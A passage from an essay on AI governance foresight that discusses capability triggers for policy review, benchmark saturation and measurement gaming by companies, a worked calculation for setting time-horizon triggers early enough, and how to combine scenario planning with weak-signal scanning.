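Sarma and colleagues want governments to name in advance the events that will make them revisit their plans. Their triggers include the automation of more than half of AI research and an AI system that completes software projects lasting several weeks by itself. They connect each indicator to a question that divides experts. For example, scores on problems unlike anything in the training data bear on whether present methods are enough, and productivity figures bear on how fast an economy absorbs AI. They consider yearly assessments too slow if transformative AI could arrive in the late 2020s, and would prefer something like the monitoring in quantitative finance, where analysts follow many imperfect measures in real time.

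They also warn against "trip wires" that would set off a response automatically. AI systems have passed professional exams and mastered tests that were meant to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. A trigger in their scheme therefore starts a review. A false alarm then leads only to a review, but officials can also explain away every alarm. One compromise would be to attach a small, reversible step to each trigger, such as hiring ten more testers.

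Companies can also appear to reach a trigger, or avoid reaching it, by choosing what to measure. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's new code, but OpenAI's agents still fail at most of the company's longer research tasks. Whether AI has automated half of AI research depends on which measure is used. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Meta, which entered a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 model in a public ranking.

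Measures of AI progress become less useful as models improve, even when nobody games them. In early 2026 Sarma and colleagues recommended FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, as a test designed to stay useful far longer than most. That September, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the benchmark's hardest tier and that Epoch had declared the tier saturated. Sarma and colleagues expect tests to saturate and recommend using several measures at once, with secret questions and regular replacements. That should help with saturation, but it helps less with gaming if the same few laboratories supply most of the figures.

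A trigger can also come too late. Trend lines can help show how early to set it, which scenarios and weak signals can't do alone. Suppose the agency expects serious danger once AI can do tasks that take a person 160 hours, about a month of work, and needs a year to prepare. If this time horizon doubles every four months, it will double three times in that year, so the agency has to start preparing at 20 hours. If it measures the horizon only once a year, it may notice a year late that AI has reached 20 hours. To be safe, it would have to set the trigger at 2.5 hours, when the danger is still six doublings away and few people will take it seriously. With monthly measurements, it can wait until about 17 hours. METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in May 2026, so under these assumptions the agency should have started preparing around then.

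A shorter doubling time would set off the alarm earlier, and a sudden break may leave no time between alarm and danger, so Sarma and colleagues want governments to build some capabilities before any trigger, including the expertise to test models and the capacity to support workers who lose their jobs.

### When a list of futures narrows attention

Rowe and colleagues cite Mintzberg's objection that managers who have worked through a few scenarios may wait for those events and fail to recognise anything else. A list of flags could make this worse, because scanners would have official permission to ignore whatever isn't on it.

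Rowe and colleagues reply that scanning probably narrows attention even more, since scanners see only what has already left a trace. This is a fair point about scanning alone, but it doesn't show that combining the methods avoids the problem. The backward method is also narrow, because it starts from what the organisation already wants. The testing agency would find threats to testing and could easily miss a future in which AI is safe but a handful of people control it.

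Their other suggestions are more useful. They would ask knowledgeable outsiders and insiders to rate the same factors, and treat a factor as a blind spot if outsiders find it much more important and uncertain than insiders do. For futures that leave no trace, they recommend arrangements that limit the organisation's losses whatever happens, while leaving it free to gain. One study in their review describes a scanning system that searches for unexpected signals as well as known indicators. The agency could set aside a third of its scanners' time for items that match no flag, and give the best of these items to the next scenario team. It would find fewer signs of the futures it has listed, but it might learn that the list is wrong.

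### Has anyone tested the combination?

Nobody seems to have tested scenarios and scanning for weak signals together against either method alone. Rowe and colleagues reviewed mostly case studies, literature reviews and proposals, and their own university exercise had no comparison group. McCaslin and colleagues compared only two sets of questions, and relied on forecasters' opinions of what they would learn from them.

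The argument for combining the methods is still good, because a scenario becomes outdated if nobody monitors developments, and scanning produces long lists when no question guides it. How much the combination helps in practice is unknown. Since using both takes more work, a trial of scenarios and scanning could add teams that use both but have the same number of hours as the other teams.

Back-testing the flags would take less work. Rowe and colleagues mention a 2017 exercise on the future of Botswana, whose flags for a very bad outcome were a slowdown in foreign investment and a failure to diversify the economy away from diamonds. Enough time has passed to check whether those flags appeared, what followed, and which of Botswana's troubles since then had no flag.
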